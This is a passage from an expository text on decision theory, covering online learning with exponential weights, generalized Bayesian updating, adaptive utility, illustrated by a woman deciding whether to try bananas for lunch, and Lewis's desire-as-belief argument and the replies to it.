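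A learner with exponential weights can pick an expert at random, using the weights as probabilities, while Tesfatsion's agent always chooses the policy with the highest score. Her rule is a version of "follow the leader", with a head start for the policies the agent favoured at first. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) describes how this can go wrong. Suppose one expert's losses run 1/2, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the other's run 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. From the second round onwards, the leading expert loses 1 every round, although each expert loses only about 1/2 a round on average. This doesn't contradict Tesfatsion's convergence theorem, because the theorem concerns expected utility, and the two experts are about equally good by the observed frequencies.

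A learner who spreads her choices does better here, but the size of *η* now matters. If the merchant divided all her scores by ten, the weights after a demand of 3 would be 0.21, 0.35 and 0.44 instead of 0.0005, 0.08 and 0.92. An order of 3 would still have the largest weight, but she would choose it less than half the time.

Balsubramani (2026), in *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time*, breaks down the learner's excess loss in each round. If $q_t(i)$ is the weight on expert *i*, $c_t(i)$ is that expert's loss and $\bar c_t$ is the learner's average loss, then

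$$\bar c_t-c_t(i)=\delta_t+\frac{\log q_{t+1}(i)-\log q_t(i)}{\eta}$$

The first term, $\delta_t$, is an immediate penalty that is never negative. The second measures how far the learner has moved towards expert *i*. If the merchant had picked her first order at random by its weight, her average profit at a demand of 3 would have been £6.81, which is £2.19 less than an order of 3 earned. About £0.98 of that shortfall corresponds to the extra weight she then puts on an order of 3, and the other £1.21 is the immediate penalty. With a fixed *η*, the second terms add up to at most $\log(1/q_1(i))/\eta$ over all rounds, so the learner can lose more while finding a good option if it started with little weight. All these comparisons use the losses the learner was given, so she can find out which expert has the lowest loss but not whether those losses measure the right thing.

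### Loss-based posteriors

Statisticians use the same formula to learn about a quantity without modelling everything that affects the data. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, consider someone who wants to estimate a population's median but has no convincing model of the whole population. The median is the value of *θ* that minimises the average of |*θ* − *x*|, so she can treat that distance as a loss and update her prior *π* by

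$$\pi(\theta\mid x)\propto e^{-w\,l(\theta,x)}\,\pi(\theta)$$

where *w* is a positive scale, equivalent to the learning rate. They require that updating on two observations in turn give the same result as updating on both together. They then look for the distribution with the lowest expected loss plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. Their coherence requirement determines the form of the penalty, and the formula follows. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood and *w* is 1, it reduces to Bayes' theorem.

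Bissiri and colleagues regard the result as beliefs about *θ*. In the merchant's case, *θ* would be the order with the highest long-run average profit. Given her profit function, that is a fact about demand, and she can have evidence about it.

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, argue that the weights usually aren't beliefs. They prove that the update matches ordinary conditioning only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to its scale and a term that depends on the data alone. The merchant's three orders happen to pass this test. Her weights are the same as if she treated the orders as three hypotheses about demand, which gave a demand of 3 probabilities of about 0.002, 0.04 and 0.87. The test would fail if she could also order 4 units. Demand never exceeds 3, so ordering 4 always earns £2 less than ordering 3. The hypothesis for ordering 4 would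 therefore have to make every level of demand less likely than the hypothesis for ordering 3 does, which is impossible because the probabilities under each hypothesis must add up to 1.

When the test fails, McAlinn and Takanashi read the weights as a rule for choosing at random. An agent who maximises expected utility has no reason to randomise except to break a tie, so she must also care about staying close to some default rule, which takes the place of the prior. On this reading, *w* is how much she cares about staying close to that rule, which makes it part of her preferences.

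### Choosing the scale

A probability model fixes the scale of a log-likelihood, but the statistician has to choose *w* for any other loss. Bissiri and colleagues suggest, among other methods, asking how many observations the prior is worth. The total weight in the merchant's Dirichlet distribution measured the same quantity.

Another approach is to choose *w* so that the posterior is as spread out as the estimates would be if someone collected the data many times. Suppose the merchant estimates average demand from *n* weeks using squared loss, and has so much data that her prior hardly matters. The posterior variance is 1/(2*wn*), and the variance of the *n*-week average is $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of weekly demand. The two are equal when *w* is $1/(2\sigma^2)$. If weekly demand has a variance of 4, this gives a *w* of 1/8.

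Most problems have no such simple answer. Tanaka (2026), in *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching*, estimates both variances from a trial posterior, then fits the model once more at the corrected scale. In his simulations, a rival resampling method needed a median of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 fits, depending on the problem. The right scale also depends on which quantity the statistician cares about. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) explains that a single number can match all the variances and covariances only in a special case. Other methods choose the scale that gives the best predictions, which may not represent uncertainty correctly.

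*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) treats the scale as unknown and learns it from held-out data. The same method can also learn adjustable parameters of the loss function, so evidence does change the loss. But the method has one version for accurate predictions and another for accurate estimates, and the statistician has to choose between them before she can learn anything about the loss from the data.

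## Cyert and DeGroot's adaptive utility

Tesfatsion's merchant could score last week's orders only because she knew how much each result was worth to her. People often don't know how much they would value things they have never tried. In 1975 the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed what they called adaptive utility, in which an agent can be uncertain about her own utility function and treat this like any other uncertainty. She starts with a prior over the utility functions she might have, revises it by Bayes' theorem as she gains experience, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility, averaged over those functions.

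In *Adaptive Utility*, Cyert and DeGroot (1987) mention earlier attempts to explain inconsistent choices with a utility function that varies at random. If a diner orders fish one week and steak the next, the earlier explanation is that her tastes fluctuated, whereas Cyert and DeGroot's is that she may have had the same tastes all along and learned more about them.

Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, argues that this kind of learning is common. Buyers test-drive cars and companies hand out free samples, which would be pointless if everyone already knew how much they liked the product. He quotes Herbert Simon's remark that an organism "does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese". The test drive is weaker evidence than Simon's example, because the buyer also learns facts about the car, such as how noisy the engine is.

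### A fixed state of mind

Houlding labels each candidate utility function with a parameter *θ*, which he calls the agent's state of mind. He uses the name adaptive utility for the average itself, so the adaptive utility of a decision *d* is

$$u_a(d)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,u(d\mid\theta)$$

where $u(d\mid\theta)$ is the utility of *d* if *θ* is her true state of mind.

In Houlding's account, the agent's state of mind is fixed, and she can't choose it. Experience changes only her beliefs about it. Her state of mind affects how much an outcome is worth to her, but not which outcome she gets. He contrasts this with theories in which tastes evolve. In one of these, an agent accepts that her tastes may change but always decides as if her present tastes will last, and re-evaluates them at the next decision.

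Cyert and DeGroot thought adaptive utility could help explain fashions, because consumers might abandon a product after revising their beliefs about how much they like it. Houlding thinks fashions are more likely to come from changes in people's actual utilities, which adaptive utility excludes by holding *θ* fixed.

### Lunch for two days

Houlding's running example is a woman who buys a piece of fruit for lunch. She has eaten many apples but has never tasted a banana. Suppose an apple has a utility of 0.6 for her, and she thinks a banana is equally likely to have a utility of 1 or 0.1.

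| | She likes bananas (0.5) | She dislikes them (0.5) | Adaptive utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Banana | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

If she will buy only one lunch, she should choose the apple. For a single decision, adaptive utility leads to the same choice as ordinary expected utility with the averages in the last column.

Now suppose she will also buy lunch tomorrow, the utilities of the two lunches add up, and she will know after one banana whether she likes them. Two apples have a total utility of 1.2. If she tries the banana today, its expected utility is 0.55. Tomorrow she will buy another banana, with a utility of 1, if she liked the first, and an apple, with a utility of 0.6, if she didn't. Tomorrow's lunch therefore has an expected utility of 0.8, which brings the total for the two lunches to 1.35. She should try the banana first, even though it is the worse choice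 for today alone.

She should also try the banana as early as possible. Over three days, trying it on the first day has an expected utility of 0.55 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.15. Waiting until the second day gives 0.6 + 0.55 + 0.8 = 1.95, because she can use what she learns only once. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe such early exploration as an investment that yields information.

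With enough lunches ahead, even an unpromising fruit is worth trying. In one of Houlding's versions, an apple is worth 1 and a banana is worth 0 or 2. If *p* is the probability that it is worth 0, she should start with a banana over *n* lunches whenever

$$p<\frac{n}{n+1}$$

Someone who is 90 per cent sure she will dislike bananas should therefore still try one if she has at least ten lunches to buy.

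### Good's theorem and the value of a taste

The walker's forecast illustrated I. J. Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision. If an agent conditions on whichever piece of evidence $E_i$ she gets and then chooses the best act *A*,

$$\sum_i P(E_i)\,\max_A EU(A\mid E_i)\ \ge\ \max_A EU(A)$$

The proof compares her with someone who gets the same evidence but ignores it and always performs the act that looked best beforehand. The right-hand side is that person's expected utility. The agent who uses the evidence does at least as well whatever she learns, and better if some possible piece of evidence would change her mind. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces versions of the argument to an unpublished note by Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

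The proof does not require the evidence to be about the outside world. If the shop gives the woman a free sample of banana before she buys tomorrow's lunch, the expected utility of that lunch rises from 0.6 to 0.8, so the sample is worth 0.2 to her. Buying a banana today gives her the same information but lowers the expected utility of today's lunch by 0.05. The net gain is 0.15, which is the difference between 1.35 and 1.2.

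Wheeler describes the usual Bayesian view that apparent exceptions to Good's theorem involve a hidden disadvantage of learning. The worse lunch is such a disadvantage, though not a hidden one. But Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and re-examines what the proof assumes. The sample is worth 0.2 only if it informs the woman and changes nothing else she cares about. If it spoiled her appetite, or made her like bananas when she otherwise wouldn't have, the calculation would no longer apply.

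A single taste may also mislead her, since the banana might be under-ripe. If the taste is accurate 80 per cent of the time, another banana has an expected utility of 0.82 after a pleasant taste, and she goes back to apples after an unpleasant one. Trying the banana first is then worth 1.26 over two days, still more than the 1.2 she would get from apples. If the taste were accurate only 65 per cent of the time, trying the banana would be worth 1.19, and she should keep to apples unless she had a third lunch to buy. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to agents who never become certain of any evidence and update by Jeffrey's rule. This would cover a taster who is unsure what she tasted.

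Cyert and DeGroot suggested that she might learn even less from each taste, finding out only whether it was better or worse than she expected. Suppose a banana could be worth 1, 0.7 or 0.1 to her, with equal probability, so that she expects 0.6. If the first banana is better than she expected, she can rule out 0.1, and her estimate rises to 0.85. If the next is worse than she expected, she can conclude that bananas are worth 0.7.

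Uncertainty about tastes also affects how much other information is worth. In an example of Houlding's, an agent must choose between two options, one of which leads to reward *A* and the other to reward *B*, but she doesn't know which is which. She is equally unsure which reward she wants. The one she wants is worth 1 and the other 0. If she learns only where each option leads, her expected utility stays at 0.5, because she doesn't know which reward to aim for. It also stays at 0.5 if she learns only which reward she wants. If she learns both, it rises to 1.

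Houlding shows that greater certainty about tastes doesn't always make facts more valuable. Suppose the agent is unsure whether rewards *A* and *B* are both worth 1 to her, or *A* is worth nothing and *B* is worth 2. Knowing which reward each option leads to is worth 0.5 to her if she thinks the two cases equally likely, but only 0.1 if she is 90 per cent sure that both rewards are worth 1, because her choice will then probably make no difference.

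### Putting the candidates on one scale

The fruit example relied on comparing a utility of 1 if the woman likes bananas with a utility of 0.1 if she doesn't. Houlding shows that such comparisons can determine the choice. An agent has two options and two equally likely utility functions. One function gives the options utilities of 2 and 4, and the other gives them 1 and 0. Tripling the second function leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but it switches the agent's choice from the second option to the first.

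| | First utility function | Second utility function | Average | Average after tripling the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Option 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The inspector who learned from her regret had the same problem. She thought a bad batch was either four times or twice as bad as a wasted good one, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. She counted the wasted batch as one unit of loss in both cases, so she would reject a batch if its probability of being bad was above about 0.22. If she had counted the bad batch as one unit instead, the wasted batch would have been a loss of a quarter or a half of a unit, and her threshold would have been about 0.24. At a probability of 0.23, she would reject the batch on the first scale and accept it on the second.

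Boutilier (2003) calls the average "expected expected utility" and examines when maximising it is sensible. His solution, as Houlding explains it, is to assume that every candidate utility function has the same best outcome and the same worst outcome. Under each function, the agent gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, and uses the standard gamble to place everything else between them. If the woman prefers her favourite meal to any fruit, and any fruit to going hungry, whether or not she likes bananas, she can use the meal and going hungry to place the apple and the banana.

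Houlding thinks the assumption is unreasonable for many problems. If apples and bananas were the only outcomes, one utility function would rank the banana higher and the other the apple. Scaling both functions to run from 0 to 1 would then make the two fruits equally good on average, and would hide the difference between the woman loving bananas and only mildly preferring apples. Even when the best and worst outcomes are the same under every utility function, an agent may want to represent the difference in utility between them as greater in one state of mind than in another.

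His alternative is to compare pairs, each made up of a reward and a state of mind. The best pair has a utility of 1 and the worst has 0, and the agent uses the standard gamble to find the utility of every other pair.

He applies this to a patient choosing between treatments. Let *t* measure how quickly a treatment works and *s* how mild its side effects are, both from 0 to 1. The patient doesn't know whether she cares only about speed, with utility *t*, or about both equally, with utility 0.5*t* + 0.5*s*. Her best and worst pairs are the best and worst results in the state of mind where only speed matters. She judges the best result in the other state of mind to be as good as a 0.7 chance of the best pair, and the worst result as good as a 0.2 chance. The second function must therefore run from 0.2 to 0.7, which makes it

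$$u(s,t\mid\theta_2)=0.5\,(0.5t+0.5s)+0.2$$

Suppose she thinks the two states of mind are equally likely and must choose between a fast, harsh treatment (*t* = 0.8, *s* = 0.2) and a slower, milder one (*t* = 0.6, *s* = 0.9). If both functions ran from 0 to 1, the milder treatment would have the higher expected utility, at 0.675 against 0.65. On Houlding's scale, the fast treatment has the higher expected utility, at 0.625 against about 0.59.

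Houlding proves that an agent who can rank gambles over these pairs and satisfies the usual axioms must maximise adaptive utility. He applies a representation theorem twice, first to get a utility function for each state of mind and then to get one that covers them all. The utilities are outputs of her preferences, as in Savage's theorem. But the preferences are unusual, because no one can offer her a gamble whose prize is different tastes. Karni and Schmeidler had to ask Mr Smith about imaginary lotteries for a similar reason.

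### Keeping options open

Cyert and DeGroot start from an agent's uncertainty about her tastes and work out what she should choose. In 1979, the economist David Kreps showed how an observer could instead infer such uncertainty from her choices. He considered preferences between menus, where the agent picks a menu now and an item from it later.

Someone who knows exactly what she will want values a menu only as much as its best item. Suppose instead that the woman knows she will find out before tomorrow's lunch whether she likes bananas. A lunch menu with only an apple is worth 0.6 to her today, and one with only a banana is worth 0.55. A menu with both is worth 0.8, because she will be able to pick whichever fruit she then prefers. She would give up as much as 0.2 in utility to have both fruits on the menu rather than only the apple.

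Kreps required that the agent rank all menus consistently and never prefer a menu to a longer one that includes it. He also required that if adding an item to a menu gains her nothing, adding it to a longer version of that menu gains her nothing either. He proved that she then values each menu *M* as if by the formula

$$V(M)=\sum_s \max_{x\in M} U(x,s)$$

where each *s* is a possible future taste. Nobody has to tell the theorist what these tastes are, since he constructs them from her ranking of menus.

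The woman's ranking of menus, like Mr Smith's bets, doesn't determine any probabilities, because each term in the formula combines a probability with a utility. Her ranking would be the same if she thought there was only one chance in four that she liked bananas, provided that fruit mattered three times as much to her if she did like them. The theorist again needs commensurable utilities to tell the two cases apart.

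The woman might also prefer a longer menu because she doesn't know whether tomorrow's bananas will be ripe, even if she knows her tastes perfectly. Someone who avoids restaurants with tempting desserts prefers a shorter menu, which violates Kreps's axioms even if she is unsure what she will want.

Cyert and DeGroot claimed that an agent who expects to learn about her tastes may need to choose differently now, even if she will learn the same thing whatever she does. Houlding thinks this is a mistake, and the value of keeping options open helps to settle the disagreement. Suppose a friend will let the woman taste a banana this evening whatever she has for lunch. Buying an apple today is then worth 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 over two days, and buying a banana is worth 1.35, so she should buy the apple, just as she would for a single lunch.

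But Houlding's argument works only if today's choice leaves tomorrow's options open, and Cyert and DeGroot were right about choices that restrict them. Suppose the shop also sells a discounted bag of two apples, and she would have to eat the second apple tomorrow. With the discount, the bag is worth 1.38 to her in all. If she weren't going to taste her friend's banana, the bag would be her best choice, since trying a banana herself is worth only 1.35. Because she will taste it, she should buy a single apple today and wait to choose tomorrow's fruit.

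### Detergent purchases

Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane tested a closely related model on real purchases in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (1996). They used scanner data on laundry detergent, which Houlding describes as daily records for 3,000 households in two American test markets over three years. In their model, shoppers are uncertain about each brand's quality and learn about it from using the brand and seeing advertisements, neither of which is fully reliable.

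Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013), in *Learning Models*, set out how a shopper in this model updates her beliefs. She starts with a normal distribution for a brand's quality, with mean *m* and variance *v*. Each use gives her a reading *x* of the quality, with random error of variance *σ*². After *n* uses, her estimate is

$$\frac{m/v+\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i/\sigma^2}{1/v+n/\sigma^2}$$

Suppose she expects a quality of 5, both variances are 4, and her first wash gives a reading of 8. Her estimate rises to 6.5 and its variance falls to 2. A second reading of 8 raises the estimate to 7.

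This formula gives an old wash as much weight as a recent one. Marketing researchers had often predicted purchases with a measure of loyalty that gave recent purchases more weight. Erdem and Keane found that their formula fitted the data better than such measures and better predicted purchases in data they hadn't used to estimate the model. They also found that advertising had little immediate effect on sales but a strong cumulative effect.

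They also compared a model of shoppers who choose whatever looks best today with a model of shoppers who plan ahead and may try a brand to learn about it. The planning model fitted better by the usual statistical tests, but both models led to similar estimates and marketing advice. This is only modest evidence that people explore as Cyert and DeGroot recommend.

The estimates also showed that shoppers dislike risk, which discourages them from trying unfamiliar brands. If a shopper deducts half the variance of her estimate from the estimate, an unfamiliar brand with an estimated quality of 6.5 and a variance of 2 scores 5.5, so she will prefer a brand that she knows has a quality of 6. Ching and colleagues explain brand loyalty this way.

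Houlding points out that these shoppers are uncertain about the detergent, whereas his agent may know everything about a product and still not know how much she will like it. A shopper who finds that a powder removes stains has learned only its instrumental value. Scanner data can't easily separate this kind of learning from a change in taste. Ching and colleagues name habit as one of the main alternatives to learning as an explanation for repeated purchases, and think researchers will need to measure shoppers' perceptions and expectations directly to tell the two apart.

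### The function over states of mind

When the woman tastes the banana, its adaptive utility changes from 0.55 to either 1 or 0.1. But the four utilities in her table stay the same, and only the probabilities of the two columns change. A critic can therefore object that adaptive utility is ordinary expected utility with more detailed outcomes. On this view, the final outcome is "she eats a banana and likes bananas" rather than just "she eats a banana", and its utility is an input that no experience revises.

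Houlding concedes much of this, including that his method makes the state of mind part of the outcome. He also admits that an agent who worked out the utility of every pair separately would lose a major reason for using the theory, since she would again need to know all her preferences in advance, and would have more of them to know. He recommends that she instead write down a few plausible utility functions and make only the comparisons needed to put them on one scale. The patient needed only two comparisons, her 0.7 and her 0.2. This saves a great deal of work, but she can't learn whether those two numbers were right by trying treatments.

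A defender can reply that the theory still explains how people learn their own values, which the standard account leaves out. A woman can know every physical fact about bananas and still learn from eating one that she values them at 1, without that value having changed. Her estimates also meet the martingale condition, since 1 and 0.1 average to 0.55.

She could treat the numbers in the table as uncertain too. If she doubts whether liking bananas would make them worth 1 or 0.8, she can split the first column in two and give each half a probability. The larger table again contains fixed utilities, and however often she repeats this, she ends with a function that she has to supply. Houlding compares adaptive utility to a hierarchical prior, in which a statistician puts a prior on the parameters of another prior. The statistician also has to stop adding levels at some point, but evidence can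 revise her prior at every level, including the highest, while it never changes the woman's function over rewards and states of mind.

The example also works because of its subject, which makes the likelihood hard to dispute. If the woman likes bananas, she will probably enjoy the one she is eating. Houlding applies the same method to a manufacturer who doesn't know how much the damage from two faults in a new system will matter to her, compared with the cost of repairs. On her priors, the first fault has an expected cost of about 21 units and the second about 34. Repairing either costs 20 units now and more later, and she can repair only one at a time. Houlding calculates that she should repair the second fault first. She then observes how often the first one occurs and whether its effects seem severe or mild to her.

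Her reaction is good evidence of how much the damage will bother her. It is much less clearly evidence of how much the damage matters to the customers it harms, or of how much she ought to care about them. She could add a state of mind for each possible answer to these questions, but she would then need to know how probable her reaction is given each one, which is the same difficulty the inspector had with her regret.

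## Lewis's test of the idea that desires are beliefs about the good

Houlding's shopper could learn whether she likes bananas, but no evidence could revise her utility function over fruits and states of mind. She might not need that function if wanting something were just believing it to be good. Conditioning, the rule for revising her beliefs, would then revise her desires too.

The philosopher David Lewis stated the idea that desires are beliefs about the good in terms of Jeffrey's decision theory, and argued that it leads to a contradiction. He gave one proof in *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999) and a simpler one in *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted 1999). In his example, a voter in a philosophy department must choose between two job candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is her old friend, sensible and easy to work with. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy.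 She chooses Meane because she believes it would be good, all things considered, for him to get the job.

Opponents of Hume say that a belief has moved her to act against her desires. Lewis sided with Hume and replied that desires can be warm or cold. Her desire to have Neiss as a colleague is warm, and her desire to hire the best candidate is cold, but both can move her.

His opponents could say instead that the cold desire is nothing more than the belief. Lewis put this as a thesis about every rational agent. For each proposition *A* there is another proposition, *A*°, which we can read as "*A* is good", and

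$$Des(A)=P(A^\circ)$$

The right side of the equation is a probability, so desirabilities must run from 0 to 1. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, point out that Hume's followers might also want this thesis to be true. They could read "good" as "satisfies my considered desires" and accept the equation as a requirement of rationality without identifying desires with beliefs.

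### The proof

Let *A* be "Meane gets the job". The 1996 proof begins with a chain of three equalities:

$$P(A^\circ)=Des(A)=Des_A(A)=P(A^\circ\mid A)$$

The first and third are the thesis applied before and after the voter learns that Meane got the job. The second follows from Jeffrey's formula, because learning *A* doesn't change the weights on the different ways *A* could be true.

The thesis therefore requires *A* and *A*° to be independent, so learning whether Meane got the job must not change the voter's probability that appointing Meane is good. Her probabilities happen to satisfy this in the first column below, but they must also satisfy it after anything else she might learn. Suppose a colleague she trusts completely tells her that if Meane doesn't get the job, the department will have missed a good appointment. This rules out only the fourth case.

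| | Before the remark | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and that is good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| He gets it, and that is not good | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| He doesn't get it, but it would be good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| He doesn't get it, and it would not be good | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Probability that it is good** | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| **Probability that it is good, given that he gets it** | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The thesis implies that the desirability of Meane's getting the job should rise to 0.75. The voter can't also satisfy Jeffrey's formula, which implies that it should stay at 0.6 because the remark didn't rule out any of the ways in which he might get the job.

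Other evidence makes the two probabilities differ in the opposite direction. If she learns that Meane's appointment won't be both actual and good, the probability that it is good falls to about 0.43, but the probability that it is good given that he gets the job falls to 0. Hájek and Pettit conclude in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) that it wouldn't help to weaken the thesis so that desire only roughly equals belief or is proportional to it.

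The 1988 proof uses Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. If the voter only partly believes her colleague, so that the fourth case falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the probability that the appointment is good rises to 0.675 and its desirability again stays at 0.6. In general, when her probabilities for a set of possibilities $E_i$ change to $q_i$, the two sides of the thesis become

$$P'(A^\circ)=\sum_i P(A^\circ\mid E_i)\,q_i$$
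$$Des'(A)=\frac{\sum_i Des(A\wedge E_i)\,P(A\mid E_i)\,q_i}{\sum_i P(A\mid E_i)\,q_i}$$

The first is a linear function of the new probabilities and the second is a ratio of two linear functions, so they can be equal before a change and unequal after it.

The proof applies to the voter unless she is already certain whether Meane will get the job or whether that would be good. Few agents could be so certain about everything. Suppose someone leaves three possibilities open and values two of them differently. The proposition that one of those two is true then has a desirability strictly between 0 and 1, and she doesn't know whether it is true, so the proof applies to it. Arló Costa, Collins and Levi (1995) summarise a related result in their title, *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*.

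### Does learning A change its desirability?

Stefánsson and Bradley reject the middle equality. On Jeffrey's preferred scale, the tautology always has the same desirability, and a proposition's desirability approaches that value as the agent becomes surer of it. Someone who is almost certain to survive the day gets little good news when she learns that she will. Suppose Meane's getting the job is worth 0.6 to the voter, his not getting it is worth 0.4, and she thinks the two equally likely, so the tautology is worth 0.5. When she learns that he got the job, the desirability of his getting it falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Without the middle equality, independence no longer follows and the proof can't be completed.

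Schwarz derives the middle equality from Jeffrey's formula by holding the utilities of complete worlds fixed, and considers the disagreement to be about scales. But the scale matters under the thesis, because a probability has no arbitrary zero. On the scale that moves, the voter must lower her probability that the appointment is good from 0.6 to 0.5 simply because she learns that it happened.

Stefánsson and Bradley reply that the ranking of worlds from better to worse can stay the same while the numbers change. They also accept that goodness must come in degrees, and that the set of worlds that are "good to degree 0.6" changes when the agent's desirabilities do. This makes their view consistent with conditioning, but it has the drawback that propositions about goodness can change their content whenever the agent learns something.

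Lewis argued separately for the middle equality. He thought that a complete world includes the truth about what is good, so an agent can value the world by that standard without consulting her own opinions. For example, he would call a world good if pain were the only good there and everyone were about to suffer forever, though he would give that world almost no probability. Stefánsson and Bradley object that his argument requires worlds to include claims about their own goodness. Someone can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without having any view about whether it would be good for rain to be good.

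Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, proved a stronger version of Lewis's result but described several ways an anti-Humean could avoid it. One was to measure desire by causal decision theory, which weights outcomes by how likely an act would be to bring them about. The middle equality can then fail. Suppose a woman may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and another containing £1,000. A reliable predictor has put £1 million in the opaque box only if he predicted that she would take it alone. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is there, the causal expected value of taking both boxes is £501,000. Once she learns that she took both, she is almost sure the opaque box is empty, and the value falls to little more than £1,000.

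Lewis preferred causal decision theory for deciding what to do. But Hájek and Pettit explain that he thought Jeffrey's measure was right for desire, because people can want things they can't bring about, such as winning a million dollars. Byrne and Hájek found it odd that someone could want *A* all things considered, have it in her power, and yet rationally choose something else.

Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, argues that the causal version faces a similar problem. He has the agent adopt the probabilities she would assign on the supposition that *A* were true, instead of conditioning on *A*. Supposing *A* a second time changes nothing, so the causal value of *A* stays the same and a counterfactual form of independence follows. For an agent who knows the objective chances, this implies that *A* and *A*° are independent in chance. Conditioning the chances on "*A* or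 *A*°" then destroys their independence, just as the colleague's remark did. One formulation of causal decision theory blocks this argument, but Williams objects to it on other grounds.

### Letting "good" change its meaning

In Lewis's thesis, each *A* has a single proposition *A*°, and the equation applies to every agent in every state of mind. Hájek and Pettit instead let *A*° vary with the agent and her state of mind, so "Meane's getting the job is good" can express one proposition before the colleague's remark and another after it. When the probability of the old proposition rises to 0.75, the sentence may by then express a different proposition whose probability is still 0.6.

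Lewis thought this escape "too easy". For any degree of desire between 0 and 1, some proposition usually has a matching probability, but nothing makes it the proposition that *A* is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established theories of ethics have the structure this escape relies on. On a subjectivist theory, "this is good" means "I approve of this", so its content depends on the speaker. Some consequentialists say that the right act is the one with the best expected results by the agent's own probabilities, so what "right" picks out changes with those probabilities.

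These theories make disagreement hard to explain. If one voter says the appointment is good and another denies it, each reports her own attitude, so both reports can be true. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume their minds work alike will take a difference in attitude as a sign that one of them has gone wrong, and so will still have something to discuss.

The escape creates a different problem for anyone who hoped that values could be updated by conditioning, as beliefs are. Conditioning raises or lowers the probability of a fixed proposition. If *A*° changes between the first measurement and the second, the second probability isn't the first one revised in light of evidence. The voter's desire still equals one of her beliefs, but she can't use Bayes' theorem to get from the old desire to the new one. Stefánsson and Bradley's changing degrees of goodness have the same drawback.

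### Separating facts from values

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep *A*° fixed and build independence into the agent's probabilities. They describe each world as a pair of a complete set of facts and a complete set of truths about value. A pair's probability is the product of the probabilities of its two parts. If *A* is purely factual and *A*° purely evaluative, they are independent, and they remain so whatever further facts the agent learns.

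The voter's first column has this form. If she learns only who got the job, the probability that Meane's appointment is good stays at 0.6, and so does its desirability. The colleague's remark caused trouble because it was neither purely factual nor purely evaluative. Bradley and List don't claim that the separation is always possible, and they think the middle equality becomes implausible when facts and values are correlated. For example, a good high-jumper who runs slowly may hope that athletic excellence depends on jumping, but may hope for the opposite if she learns that she is going to run a fast race.

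Williams prefers to question whether an agent can learn any proposition whatever. He doesn't find it obvious that someone could learn something purely factual without changing any of her views about what is good. A rule for revising probabilities by conditioning also doesn't imply that every proposition could be an agent's total evidence. This reply needs some account of which updates are possible, and the colleague's remark seems an ordinary thing to hear.

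Bradley and List's construction is consistent, but it makes it impossible to learn about values from facts. If the two sets of probabilities are independent, each fact is equally likely under every hypothesis about value. The inspector had this difficulty when she asked how much an injury mattered. An agent like the voter could change her mind about what is good only by learning something evaluative directly.

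### Conditional belief and degrees of goodness

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, changed the thesis itself. Let desire match the belief that *A* is good given that *A* is true:

$$Des(A)=P(A^\circ\mid A)$$

In the table, this probability is 0.6 both before and after the remark, as Jeffrey's formula requires. Lewis agreed that the conditional version is consistent, but it implies that all rational agents have the same utilities for complete worlds and can differ only about which world is actual. This is because *A*° is either true or false in any complete world *A*, so its probability given *A* must be 1 or 0, and must be the same for everyone. Lewis called this "desire by necessity" and considered it the wrong kind of anti-Humeanism.

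A scale with only two levels of goodness also cannot represent how much better one good outcome is than another. Stefánsson and Bradley imagine two friends, Ann and Bob, who have fallen overboard and will drown without help. Someone on the boat is almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and almost certain that saving both would be. She also thinks saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one. Lewis's original thesis would then require a probability of nearly 2, which is impossible. If she is 90 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good and 95 per cent sure that saving both would be, the thesis implies that saving both is only about 5 per cent more desirable. The objection applies equally under causal decision theory.

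Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person desires a thing to the degree that she expects good from it. Let $G_g$ be the proposition that the world is good to degree *g*. Then

$$Des(A)=\sum_g g\,P(G_g\mid A)$$

Suppose a world is good to degree 0 if both friends drown, 1 if only one survives and 2 if both survive. If Bob has a 0.1 chance of surviving whatever happens to Ann, then Ann's survival has a desirability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, compared with 2 for the survival of both.

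Broome's equation follows from Jeffrey's formula if the utility of each world is its degree of goodness. Broome thought Humeans and anti-Humeans could both accept the equation, because they disagree only about what makes a world good. Humeans say that people's desires ultimately determine its goodness, which anti-Humeans deny.

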